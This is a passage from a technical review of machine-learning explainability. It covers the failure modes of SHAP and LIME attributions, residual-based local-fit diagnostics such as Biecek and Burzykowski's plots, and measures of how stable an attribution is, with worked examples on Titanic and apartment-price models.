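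This last property can be awkward for a high-residual instance. Suppose a model predicts 14 for an apartment and for everything like it, against an overall average of 10, and all these predictions are 5 too high. The Neighbourhood SHAP scores add up to zero. They correctly show that nothing distinguishes this apartment from its neighbours, but the analyst probably wanted to know what pushed the whole group up to 14. Ordinary SHAP scores, which add up to the gap of 4 between the prediction and the overall average, explain that more directly. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend using the two together.

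### Regional explanations

A boundary may also switch the model from one set of features to another. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, study a model that adds features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is zero or less, and adds features 3 and 4 when feature 6 is positive:

$$f(x)=(x_1+x_2)\,\mathbf 1_{x_6\le 0}+(x_3+x_4)\,\mathbf 1_{x_6>0}.$$

When feature 6 is negative, features 3 and 4 do not affect the prediction, but they still get SHAP scores. In half of all feature orders, feature 3 becomes known before feature 6, while SHAP is still averaging over both signs of feature 6. If the features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, feature 3 scores $0.25x_3$ and the active feature 1 scores $0.75x_1$. With $x_1=0.2$ and $x_3=0.9$, the inactive feature scores 0.225 and the active one only 0.15, even though there are no correlated features or sampling errors.

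Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO, which explains regions instead of single points. It trains one model with all the features and one more model for each feature, with that feature left out. For every row, it measures how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. It then groups rows with similar measurements and averages the measurements within each group. A new instance gets the averages of the group whose rows are closest to it.

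In 50 simulated runs with this switching model, R-LOCO's top-ranked features included 97% of the active ones, compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for SHAP. With a more complicated model that contained interactions, the figures were 67% for R-LOCO and 44% for both LIME and SHAP. SHAP did worse on the simple model than the formula implies. With uniform values, an inactive feature should outrank an active one in only about one comparison in six, so the experiment's settings probably account for part of the gap.

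R-LOCO's regional scores measure how much the error rises without a feature, whereas SHAP measures how far the feature moved a particular prediction. The regional scores are the same for every instance in a group, and the grouping can fail. If the output is feature 2 multiplied by the sign of feature 1, leaving out either feature raises the squared error by the same amount whether feature 1 is positive or negative, so R-LOCO cannot separate the two cases unless it also records the direction of the change. The scores may mislead for an unusual instance, because even its closest group may resemble it very little.

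### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Readers often use an attribution to guess what would happen if a feature changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods, those that are both complete and linear, offers no guarantee that such guesses will be better than chance. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data, or baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. A method is linear, in the paper's sense, if it treats features separately when the model does. If $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope along a path from the baseline to the instance.

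Now take any two ways in which the output might respond to feature $j$ within a distance $\delta$ of the instance, such as rising and falling. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide which of the two is true of the model. Call this decision rule $h$. Its specificity is its guaranteed rate of correct answers when the first behaviour is true, and its sensitivity is the guaranteed rate when the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

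$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on these attributions can guarantee a better combination.

An example with a single feature $t$ shows why. Suppose the instance is at $t=1$ and the only background row is at $t=0$, so the score is $f(1)-f(0)$. One model is $f(t)=3t$, which rises steadily from 0 to 3. Another rises from 0 to 3.5 at $t=0.5$ and then falls to 3 at $t=1$. Both get a score of +3, although increasing the feature at $t=1$ raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. If we change the first model to output 5 at $t=0$ but leave it unchanged around $t=1$, its score goes from +3 to −2. In the full proof, Bilodeau and colleagues also keep the model fixed near the instance and change it elsewhere to produce whatever score they want.

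Part of this result does not apply to gradients, because a gradient depends only on the model's behaviour at the instance, not on background data. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient can perfectly distinguish models that are sensitive to that feature from models that are nearly insensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have no such guarantee, however small the change. The gradient loses this advantage for larger changes, over which the slope may vary.

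The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the instance, and some of the background data must lie outside the neighbourhood; a single training row there can be enough. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave one way near the instance and another way further off. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models do not. The guarantee is for the worst case over all the models in the set, so the theorem does not establish how often a trained model will mislead anyone. It also does not show that completeness and linearity are incompatible, although Caraker and colleagues describe it that way.

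Two further results suggest that the worst case is not rare. For a family of simple curves, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope between a quarter and half of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions indicated how the output would respond. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. Several of the networks were at least 99% accurate on test data, so prediction errors cannot explain these failures.

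A related proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, which Bilodeau and colleagues summarise, shows that continuous attribution methods can point users in the wrong direction near a decision boundary. Bilodeau and colleagues' newer theorem applies at any instance. The practical advice that follows is to change the feature, run the model again and look at the output. This takes a few runs for one feature. Checking ten features together for a small effect, with a guarantee, could take about 20,000 runs, even if the output cannot change faster than the inputs.

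### A relevant feature with a score of zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a regression tree for which SHAP seems to rank two features in the wrong order. Each feature is 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

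The instance is (1, 1), and the prediction is 1. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2. Yet the SHAP score is 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only feature 1 known and 1.25 with only feature 2 known. Feature 1 adds 0.25 when it comes first and subtracts 0.25 when it comes second, which averages to 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to 0.25.

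Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Here feature 1 alone guarantees the prediction, so it is relevant and feature 2 is not. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, had reported the same kind of reversal for yes-or-no classifiers, also with all inputs equally likely. Létoffé and colleagues add examples whose output varies continuously, so the problem is not limited to decision trees.

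A defender of SHAP can argue that its scores measure a different kind of relevance, since they describe changes in the expected output, not guarantees. When feature 1 is unknown, learning that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and feature 2's score of 0.25 correctly reflects this. But the counterexample does rule out a common interpretation of the scores, in which zero means that a feature did not matter and a larger score means that it mattered more.

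Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the average prediction in the Shapley formula with a value of 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not. In the example, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. This discards the size of a feature's effect, and for regression the analyst has to decide how large a change in output counts as a different prediction. They also compared the new rankings with those of the SHAP software. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on the iris flower data. These figures measure how much the definitions disagree in practice, but they do not show which one a user should prefer.

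### Failures on additive models

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, tested whether attributions are reliable when there are no interactions or jumps. They used 40 tabular datasets and models that add up one term per feature. For linear regression, they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its value. For the classifiers logistic regression and naive Bayes, they explained the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two classes), which are also a sum of one term per feature. They then compared the ranking of features by true contribution with the ranking by LIME or SHAP score.

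Both methods passed the test for linear regression but often failed it for the two classifiers. Rahnama and colleagues regard this test as a basic sanity check, since we have little reason to trust a method on a complicated model if it cannot explain a simple one.

Part of the failure may come from the standard Rahnama and colleagues used, because SHAP scores subtract a baseline and their true contributions do not. Suppose a naive Bayes model adds 2 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, and the average terms in the background data are 1.8 and 0. The true contributions by their definition are 2 and 1, but the exact SHAP scores are 0.2 and 1, which reverses the order. For an additive model, exact SHAP returns each feature's term minus its average. Any disagreement must therefore come from the baseline or from sampling, as the study used a version of SHAP that approximates the scores from 5,000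 samples. The study normally standardised the numerical features, which sets each one's average to zero and removes the difference for linear terms, but not for the curved terms of naive Bayes or for categories coded as zeros and ones.

They also found that a model's predictive performance could affect the accuracy of its explanations, but the effect depended heavily on the model type and the explanation method, as did the effects of correlated and categorical features.

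### Where errors and distortions coincide

When a prediction is wrong, boundaries and sparse data are the main distortions to suspect, because they also cause prediction errors. In the function with outputs of 8 and −4, suppose the true change is at $x_1=0.1$ but the model places it at 0. The model then predicts 8 for an instance at 0.05, where the true value is −4, an error of 12, but it is correct for an instance at 2. A LIME surrogate is also more likely to mix the two sides of the boundary for the instance at 0.05.

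The other distortions can occur even when the prediction is correct. SHAP ran the model on unseen combinations of feature values to explain a perfect prediction at (1, 1). The theorems about collinearity and about complete and linear scores don't depend on observed outcomes, so they apply to accurate and inaccurate predictions alike.

In sparse regions, where the model's output may already be unstable, a local attribution may also depend on very few comparisons. The Neighbourhood SHAP score of an apartment with 200 close neighbours in the background data averages over many comparisons, but an isolated apartment's score may depend on two or three rows. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues note that narrow neighbourhood widths make the scores more variable in such regions, and suggest adapting the width to the data. One of their rules would prevent the closest quarter of the rows from carrying more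 than three quarters of the weight. For an isolated apartment, this means including rows that are not much like it.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also describe a 42-year-old with a high income to whom a model gave a probability of only 0.09 of having one. The SHAP score was positive for age and negative for education, but both signs reversed when they averaged the SHAP scores of similar people. They chose this case because the model performed poorly on it, and they did not report a well-predicted person from the same data for comparison, so the reversal may be unrelated to the error.

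## How can an analyst check whether the model fits well around the instance?

The instance in the worked example has a residual of −5. An analyst can check the residuals of similar instances to see whether the model is wrong about this instance alone or about everything like it. If they are close to zero, the instance is an exception, perhaps because of a recording error or a feature missing from the data. If they are all near −5, the model's predictions are too high throughout the region. If half are near +5 and half near −5, the outcome may be hard to predict from these features, or the model may be missing a distinction between two kinds of case.

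In *Local-diagnostics Plots*, Biecek and Burzykowski turn this idea into two plots. For the local-fidelity plot, the analyst picks the rows most similar to the instance (its neighbours) and compares a histogram of their residuals with one for the remaining rows. "Fidelity" here means how well the model fits locally, not how well a surrogate matches the model. For the local-stability plot, the analyst draws a curve for each neighbour showing how its prediction would change with one feature, then adds the neighbour's residual. The neighbours are real rows, so they have observed outcomes, unlike the copies LIME generates.

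### Which rows count as neighbours?

Biecek and Burzykowski normally use the Gower distance, which can handle numbers and categories together. It averages the differences between two rows over $p$ features:

$$d(x_i,x_j)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} d^k(x_i^k,x_j^k).$$

For a numerical feature, $d^k$ is the absolute difference divided by the feature's observed range. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the two values are the same and 1 if they differ. (The online chapter prints the categorical term the other way round, which would make it a similarity.)

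One of the textbook's examples is Henry, a 47-year-old man who travelled alone in first class on the Titanic, paid 25 pounds and boarded at Cherbourg. The model uses seven features, and ages in the data run from 0 to 74. A boy of 4 who otherwise matched Henry would be at a distance of (43/74)/7 ≈ 0.08 from him, while a man who differed only in having boarded at Southampton would be at 1/7 ≈ 0.14. The boy therefore counts as the closer neighbour, although *Datasets and models*, another chapter of the textbook, reports that a larger proportion of children under five survived.

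This happens because the Gower distance gives every feature the same weight and ignores correlations between them. The analyst can restrict it to a few important features, or use the proximity measure from random forests, which is the share of trees in which two rows land in the same leaf. Features that the trees rarely use have little effect on it. But the proximity measure requires a fitted forest, and the check becomes partly circular if that forest is also the model being checked. Rows that share most of their leaves get similar predictions by construction, so the model will look stable. If the forest wrongly ignores a feature, its proximity measure will largely ignore that feature too.

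The analyst also chooses the number of neighbours. Biecek and Burzykowski found that about 20 often works well, while the documentation of DALEX's *predict_diagnostics*, the R function that performs the calculations for both plots, gives a default of 50. The function from the previous section with outputs of 8 and −4 shows how much this choice can matter. The model places the jump at $x_1=0$, but the true jump is at 0.1, so every row between them has a residual of −12. Suppose the rows are evenly spaced, with ten of them in that gap and the instance in the middle of it.

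| Nearest rows used | Share with a residual of −12 | Mean residual | Median residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | −12 | −12 |
| 50 | 20% | −2.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 10% | −1.2 | 0 |

The model looks badly wrong around the instance with 10 neighbours but nearly fine with 100. Smaller neighbourhoods are not always better, because real residuals also contain noise. The standard error of the mean of $k$ independent residuals is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{k}$, so going from 50 neighbours to 10 more than doubles it. Trying several sizes takes little effort, and a shift that appears only in the smallest neighbourhood is either very local or due to chance.

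### An apartment with underpriced neighbours

Biecek and Burzykowski's clearest example of poor local fit comes from simulated data on apartments in Warsaw. A random forest predicts the price per square metre, which ranges from 1,607 to 6,595 euros. Its root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) is 283 euros on 9,000 apartments that it did not train on. The forest's residuals are roughly symmetric around zero over the whole dataset, but for the 25 nearest neighbours of one apartment they centre on about 500 euros, so its predictions for apartments like this one are too low by about that much.

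That shift is nearly twice the forest's typical error and is unlikely to be due to chance. If the neighbours' residuals have a standard deviation of about 283 euros, the mean of 25 residuals has a standard error of about 57 euros, and the shift is almost nine times as large.

*Local Goodness-of-Fit Plots / Wangkardu Explanations*, the SmarterPoland.pl blog post that first proposed these plots, gives a likely reason. For a large apartment in the same kind of data, the observed prices of all 18 neighbours were above the forest's predictions. Other diagnostics showed that the forest was heavily biased for expensive apartments. The post calls these residuals negative because it uses the opposite sign convention from the textbook, so readers of such plots should check whether residuals are observed minus predicted or the reverse.

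SHAP scores for the apartment with the 25 neighbours would not explain the missing 500 euros. The residuals show that similar apartments have the same shortfall, so a data-entry error in this one row is unlikely to be the cause.

A single error score for the neighbourhood can hide this kind of shift. Correia, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability*, describe a method called CONFINE, which uses the mean squared error of the nearest neighbours. That number combines two things:

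$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i^2=\bar r^{\,2}+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the square of the average shift, and the second is the spread around it. If all the neighbours have residuals of −5, the mean squared error is 25 and comes entirely from the shift. If half have residuals of +5 and half −5, the error is also 25 but comes entirely from the spread. A histogram of the residuals shows the difference between these cases.

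### A tiny p-value for a Titanic passenger

A random forest gives Henry a 0.246 probability of surviving. To check the fit around him, Biecek and Burzykowski request 100 neighbours from the software and compare their residuals with everyone else's in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic, $D$, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, here 0.478, with a p-value of about 4 in 10 billion. From the histograms, they suggest that the neighbours' residuals might be shifted slightly towards positive values, which would mean that the forest underestimates survival. They then draw a local-stability plot with what they describe as 10 neighbours. It shows more negative residuals than positive ones, which they take as a possible sign that the forest overestimates survival.

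The verdict seems to reverse with the size of the neighbourhood, but both calculations probably used the same 50 neighbours. According to the function's source code, *Instance Level Residual Diagnostics*, the relevant setting is spelled "neighbors". The chapter's code spells it "neighbours", which the function does not recognise, so it falls back on its default of 50. The printed p-value supports this. For groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ rows, the usual approximation is

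$$p\approx 2\exp\!\Big(-2D^2\,\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\Big).$$

The dataset has 2,207 people. With 50 neighbours and 2,157 others, the formula gives 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matches the printed value. With 100 neighbours it would give about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Because survival is a yes-or-no outcome, most of the neighbours' residuals can be negative even when their mean is positive. Suppose the forest gives each of 50 neighbours a survival probability of 0.25, and 15 of them survived. The survivors have residuals of +0.75 and the other 35 have residuals of −0.25. The mean residual is +0.05, because 30% survived and the forest predicted 25%. Even if the forest were exactly right, three quarters of the residuals would be negative. For a classifier, it is therefore safer to compare the neighbours' average predicted probability with the share of them that had the outcome.

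The p-value also does not measure the size of a bias, because it depends on the amount of data as well as the gap between the distributions. With the same $D$ of 0.478 but only 10 neighbours, the formula gives a p-value of about 0.02.

A large $D$ does not necessarily mean that the model is biased. Suppose the forest gives all of Henry's neighbours a probability of 0.25 and exactly 25% of them survive, while it gives everyone else a probability of 0.10 and exactly 10% survive. The mean residual is zero in both groups. But three quarters of the neighbours have a residual of −0.25, which is lower than any residual in the other group, so $D$ is 0.75. This very large difference arises only because Henry's neighbours had a different chance of survival from everyone else. To measure the size of a bias, an analyst should use the mean residual, in the units of the prediction, with its standard error.

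### What-if curves for the neighbours

The curves in a local-stability plot are ceteris-paribus profiles, from the Latin for "other things being equal". *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, an earlier draft of a chapter from the same textbook, defines the curve for feature $j$ of an instance $x_*$ as

$$h^{j}_{x_*}(z)=f\big(x_*^{\,j|=z}\big),$$

which is the model's prediction when feature $j$ takes the value $z$ and the other features stay as they are. Changing Henry's class from first to second lowers his predicted chance of survival from 0.246 to 0.054, and third class gives 0.100. Making him a member of the deck crew raises it to 0.454, but this last figure describes somebody who could not have existed. Crew members have a fare of zero in the data, and the calculation leaves Henry with his 25-pound ticket. The chapter warns that correlated features can lead to such unrealistic inputs.

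To make a local-stability plot, the analyst draws the curve for the instance and one for each neighbour, then adds a vertical line from each neighbour's prediction to its observed value. The line's colour shows which of the two is higher.

If the curves are parallel, changing the feature has the same effect on every neighbour. An additive model produces parallel curves because its output is a function of feature $j$ plus a function of the other features, so the curves can differ only by a constant. If the curves cross or diverge, the feature interacts with others, and a single attribution score for it blends several effects.

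The closer together the curves lie, the less the small differences between neighbours affect the prediction. Biecek and Burzykowski treat wide spacing as a sign of potential instability, and the residuals help to interpret it. If the residuals are short, the model may be responding to real differences between the neighbours, such as their class on the ship. If they are long, the model's responses look more like noise.

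Henry's neighbours have age curves that lie fairly close together. Their curves for class are also close but not parallel, so the effect of class depends on other features. The age curves are far apart around Johnny D, an eight-year-old boy travelling in first class without parents or siblings, although the residuals there have both signs and so don't suggest an overall bias. The survival probabilities predicted by the textbook's four Titanic models also vary more for Johnny, from 0.22 to 0.77, compared with 0.18 to 0.43 for Henry. Two passengers are weak evidence, but here both the curves and the spread of predictions give more reason to doubt the model around Johnny than around Henry.

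Biecek and Burzykowski acknowledge that both plots lack an objective measure of quality and are mainly suitable for exploration. They also advise drawing curves only for the most important features, because the plots become unwieldy with many.

### Residuals from the training data

The Titanic models were a poor test of local fit because the textbook fits and examines them on the same rows. Residuals are usually smaller on training rows than on new ones. In *Dortmund real estate market analysis*, a blog post about property prices, a random forest had a root-mean-square error of 93 on its training data and 152 in cross-validation, which tests predictions on rows left out of training. Using training rows can also make a local bias look smaller. In the earlier random-forest example, the out-of-bag residual was −5, but the full forest's was only about −2.2.

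Some automatic checks have this problem too. *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2024) treats a prediction as reliable on local fit if the classifier is accurate enough on the nearest training rows. Wolski's forest made many out-of-bag errors but none on its training rows, so by this measure its local fit would be perfect everywhere. Peracchio and colleagues also train a second model to reproduce the check's result, so that a hospital can use the check without access to the original patients' data. Their method is available as a Python library, Rel-AI, whereas Biecek and Burzykowski knew of no Python version of their own plots.

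The analyst can avoid this problem by taking the neighbours from data that the model did not train on, or by using out-of-bag predictions. The DALEX documentation refers to neighbours in the validation data, but the function searches whatever data the analyst supplies. It also doesn't exclude the instance itself, so an instance in those data becomes its own nearest neighbour. If its residual is −5 and the other nine of 10 neighbours have residuals of zero, the mean residual is −0.5.

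### Instances without close neighbours

The function always returns the requested number of rows, however far away they are. For an isolated apartment, the 20 "neighbours" may have little in common with it, and their residuals then don't measure the model's accuracy near that apartment. Researchers who assess individual predictions therefore often combine a local-fit check with a density check, which tests whether the instance is close to any training data.

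In chemistry, *A novel applicability domain technique for mapping predictive reliability* computes each training compound's average distance to its nearest neighbours and sets a reference value with the outlier rule that Lucic and colleagues apply to errors. It uses this value to set the width of each compound's neighbourhood, but an analyst could also use it as a simple cutoff for flagging instances whose nearest neighbours are unusually distant.

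Checking local fit alone may not reveal that a model is wrong at the instance. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) uses ensembles of decision trees to correct forecasts at Australian weather stations. On 30 March 2023, the dew point at Archerfield Airport fell below anything in the roughly two months of training data, and the model greatly overestimated it. Decision trees cannot extrapolate, so the SHAP value of the most important feature stopped changing once the feature left its training range. The attribution was correct about the model, whose output no longer changed with that feature. The nearest training rows would have been at the edge of the training range, where the model may have fitted well, so a check of their residuals could easily have missed the problem.

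The study flags such cases by checking whether the most important feature is outside its training range. This check flagged about 0.5% of forecasts, and at some stations their typical error was up to twice the average. The study also flags a forecast for poor local fit if the average absolute error on the three nearest training points is at least twice the 90th percentile of all training errors. The evidence for this second rule is harder to interpret because the study describes the flagged forecasts' errors as "0.6-1.5 times greater than average". If these figures are ratios, the flagged forecasts at some stations were more accurate than usual. An average over three neighbours is also very noisy.

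More recent evidence favours checking both density and local fit. Correia and colleagues compared several methods on 442 patients held out from a logistic regression's training data, and methods that combined the two checks generally did better than those that used density alone. They used only one clinical dataset and did not test local fit alone.

### Good local fit with different attributions

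A model can pass all these residual checks and still have misleading attributions. The four models in the previous section's first example would have identical local-fidelity plots, with every residual at zero, yet their SHAP scores for (1, 1) differ widely.

The what-if curves do distinguish these models. If feature 2 changes from 1 to 0 while feature 1 stays at 1, the output remains 1 for the model that copies feature 1, falls to 0 for the model that copies feature 2, and jumps to 5 for the erratic model. The input (1, 0) is unrealistic, so the curve doesn't show what would happen in practice. But SHAP uses the same input, so an analyst who sees the jump to 5 can tell that the SHAP scores depend on an output that has never been compared with an observed value.

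## Does the attribution hold for nearby inputs?

To test whether an attribution is stable, an analyst has to compute it more than once and compare the results. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) sorts such tests by whether the analyst changes the input, the model or the settings of the explanation method between runs. The simplest test is to rerun the method with nothing changed, since LIME and SHAP often involve random sampling and can return different scores for the same instance. Unlike residuals, these tests don't use the observed outcome, so an analyst can run them before knowing whether the prediction is wrong.

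### Rerunning the method

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, introduced LEAF, a Python package that repeats LIME or SHAP on one instance, 50 times in their experiments. From each run it keeps the $K$ features with the largest scores. It then compares the lists $A$ and $B$ from two runs by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

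$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Reiteration similarity is the number of features that two runs' lists share, divided by the number of different features across both lists, averaged over pairs of runs. If two lists of four features have three in common, they contain five different features in total, so their similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. The order of the features and the size of their scores don't affect it. Long lists look stable automatically because they have to overlap. With 10 features and lists of eight, any two lists share at least six, so the similarity cannot fall below 0.6.

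In one example, a random forest used 10 features, mainly personality traits, to predict whether a person often consumed caffeine. SHAP returned the same four features in every run, but LIME did not. SHAP was consistent because 10 features have only 1,024 subsets, and the software can evaluate them all. By default it evaluates up to 2,048 subsets plus two per feature, which is enough to cover every subset of 11 features. With more features, it samples. On datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, SHAP's lists also varied between runs, and Amparore and colleagues concluded that SHAP is not more stable than LIME in general. Explanations were least repeatable for neural networks and support vector machines, while whether the prediction was correct did not seem to matter much.

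An analyst may also want to know how far down the list the order can be trusted. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method 50 times and treat each feature's 50 scores as a distribution. They then measure how little the distributions of two features overlap, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$, this distance is

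$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Suppose two features have average scores of 0.30 and 0.28, and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. The distance is 0.81. If the averages were 0.30 and 0.29, it would be only 0.55. The analyst sets a minimum distance and counts how many features from the top of the ranking meet it. Conti and colleagues call this number k-stability.

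For random forests on four datasets, SHAP's k-stability was at least as high as LIME's on 74% to 100% of instances. On two of the datasets, SHAP returned practically the same scores on every run, so its features were perfectly separated. But if a method has no randomness, even scores of 0.300 and 0.299 count as perfectly separated, and TreeSHAP, which does not sample, would pass on every instance. Rerunning a method reveals only its sampling noise, which an analyst can usually reduce by taking more samples.

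Training adds a different kind of randomness. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, repeatedly resample the data, refit the model and compute SHAP scores for the rows left out of each sample. For each refitted model they add up a feature's absolute scores over these rows, and then they summarise the totals from all the refits in one number:

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}.$$

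$P_{0j}$ is the share of refits in which feature $j$ has a total of zero, $m_j$ is the median of its other totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation. A feature with a median of 10 and no zero totals scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2 and 20 if it is 5.

The need for RoSHAP is clearest when a dataset has many features and few rows. On a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements, three splits into training and test data produced three models that classified the test patients perfectly but had different top genes. A researcher choosing genes for costly laboratory tests would want the ones that recur across models. RoSHAP is less useful for investigating one wrong prediction, because none of the refitted models made that prediction.

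### Does the surrogate match the model?

A method can return the same list every time and still describe the model badly. LEAF therefore also compares the model $f$ with the linear surrogate $g$ that the attribution implies. Its local fidelity score measures how well the two agree on the classes of perturbed copies of the instance. Its local concordance score compares their outputs at the instance itself, using only the $K$ features that the user sees:

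$$\max\big(0,\;1-|f(x)-g(x)|\big).$$

In the caffeine example, LIME had higher local fidelity than SHAP (0.762 versus 0.375) but lower average local concordance (0.78 versus 0.949). SHAP's explanation with four features gave 0.67, while the model's prediction was 0.72, because SHAP scores add up to the prediction only when the user sees all of them.

SHAP's low fidelity is partly due to how the test works. SHAP does not fit a surrogate, so Amparore and colleagues construct one by dividing each score by the feature's distance from its background value. The result is an average slope between the background and the instance, which may differ greatly from the slope at the instance if the curve levels off, as $1-e^{-5x}$ does. They also point out that the test copies come from the same distribution that LIME uses to fit its surrogate, which favours LIME. The figure of 0.375 is a good reason not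 to use these SHAP scores to predict the effect of small changes, but it does not show that they are inaccurate measures of each feature's contribution.

A surrogate with misleading coefficients can also have high fidelity. If the model assigns nearly every copy to the same class, any surrogate that always predicts that class will match the model on nearly every copy.

Prescriptivity, another LEAF measure, tests whether acting on the surrogate has the expected effect on the model. The package finds the nearest point at which the surrogate's output is 0.5 and runs the model there. For a fictional 49-year-old smoker with a predicted heart risk of 0.81, reaching that point meant changing three features, including a cut in systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5. The model's output fell to about 0.49, so the surrogate approximated the boundary well in this case, which Amparore and colleagues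 picked for its high score. On the caffeine data, surrogates for neural networks and support vector machines approximated the boundary poorly, whichever method produced them.

### The change in the explanation per change in the input

LEAF's measures do not show whether a slightly different instance would get a similar attribution. To measure this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and look for the largest ratio within a small distance $\varepsilon$:

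$$L(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of scores for $x$, and the double bars stand for length, so the numerator is the distance between two lists. This is a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which describes how fast a function can change. A lower value means a more stable attribution.

The linear version of the worked example has weights of 3 and 1. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the gradient's ratio is 0. SHAP's ratio is 3, because raising feature 1 by 0.1 raises its SHAP value by 0.3. Both attributions are correct, and their ratios differ only because the gradient measures slopes and SHAP measures contributions. The ratio also depends on units. If the model predicted in euros instead of thousands of euros, SHAP's ratio would be 3,000. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no general cutoff and use the ratio to compare methods,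 but the example shows that these comparisons can also mislead.

In their demonstration with two features, LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier but varied greatly within small neighbourhoods for a neural network. Some of this variation may come from the network itself. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a limit on how much SHAP scores can vary between nearby inputs. In its simplest form, if the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two nearby inputs, the SHAP scores for $d$ features change by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ times that distance. For the linear model, $L$ is $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\approx 3.2$, so the limit is about 8.9, well above the actual ratio of 3. A smooth model therefore has fairly smooth SHAP scores. The theorem gives no guarantee where the output jumps, because no finite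 $L$ exists there.

A low ratio does not mean the scores are accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared explanations of logistic regression and naive Bayes with the models' known feature contributions. SHAP was the most stable method by the Lipschitz ratio. LIME appeared the least stable overall, but its scores were the closest to those contributions.

The analyst must also decide what counts as a small change. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of systems that detect attacks on connected devices, added noise equal to 1% of each feature's interquartile range, the gap between its first and third quartiles. It changed only nine continuous traffic statistics, because an on/off flag cannot change slightly. It accepted an altered copy only if the model predicted the same class with similar confidence.

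### Comparing rankings across a neighbourhood

Comparing the order of the features instead of their scores avoids the problem with units. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, turn this idea into a procedure for deciding whether to trust the explanation of a new instance. They generate a neighbourhood $\mathcal N$ of at least 100 altered copies, explain each one, and average the rank correlation between its explanation and the original:

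$$\hat{R}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{\tilde x\in\mathcal N}\rho\big(e(x),e(\tilde x)\big),\qquad \rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

The correlation $\rho$ is Spearman's coefficient in its form for rankings without ties. There are $m$ features, and $d_j$ is the number of places feature $j$ moves between the two rankings. If the rankings are identical, $\rho$ is 1.

Vascotto and colleagues explain neural networks for tabular data by combining three methods designed for networks: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two pass the output back through the network layer by layer and divide it among the features. The combined explanation is a weighted average of the three rankings, with a penalty for features to which the methods assign different signs. Vascotto and colleagues left out LIME and SHAP, which they considered too unstable.

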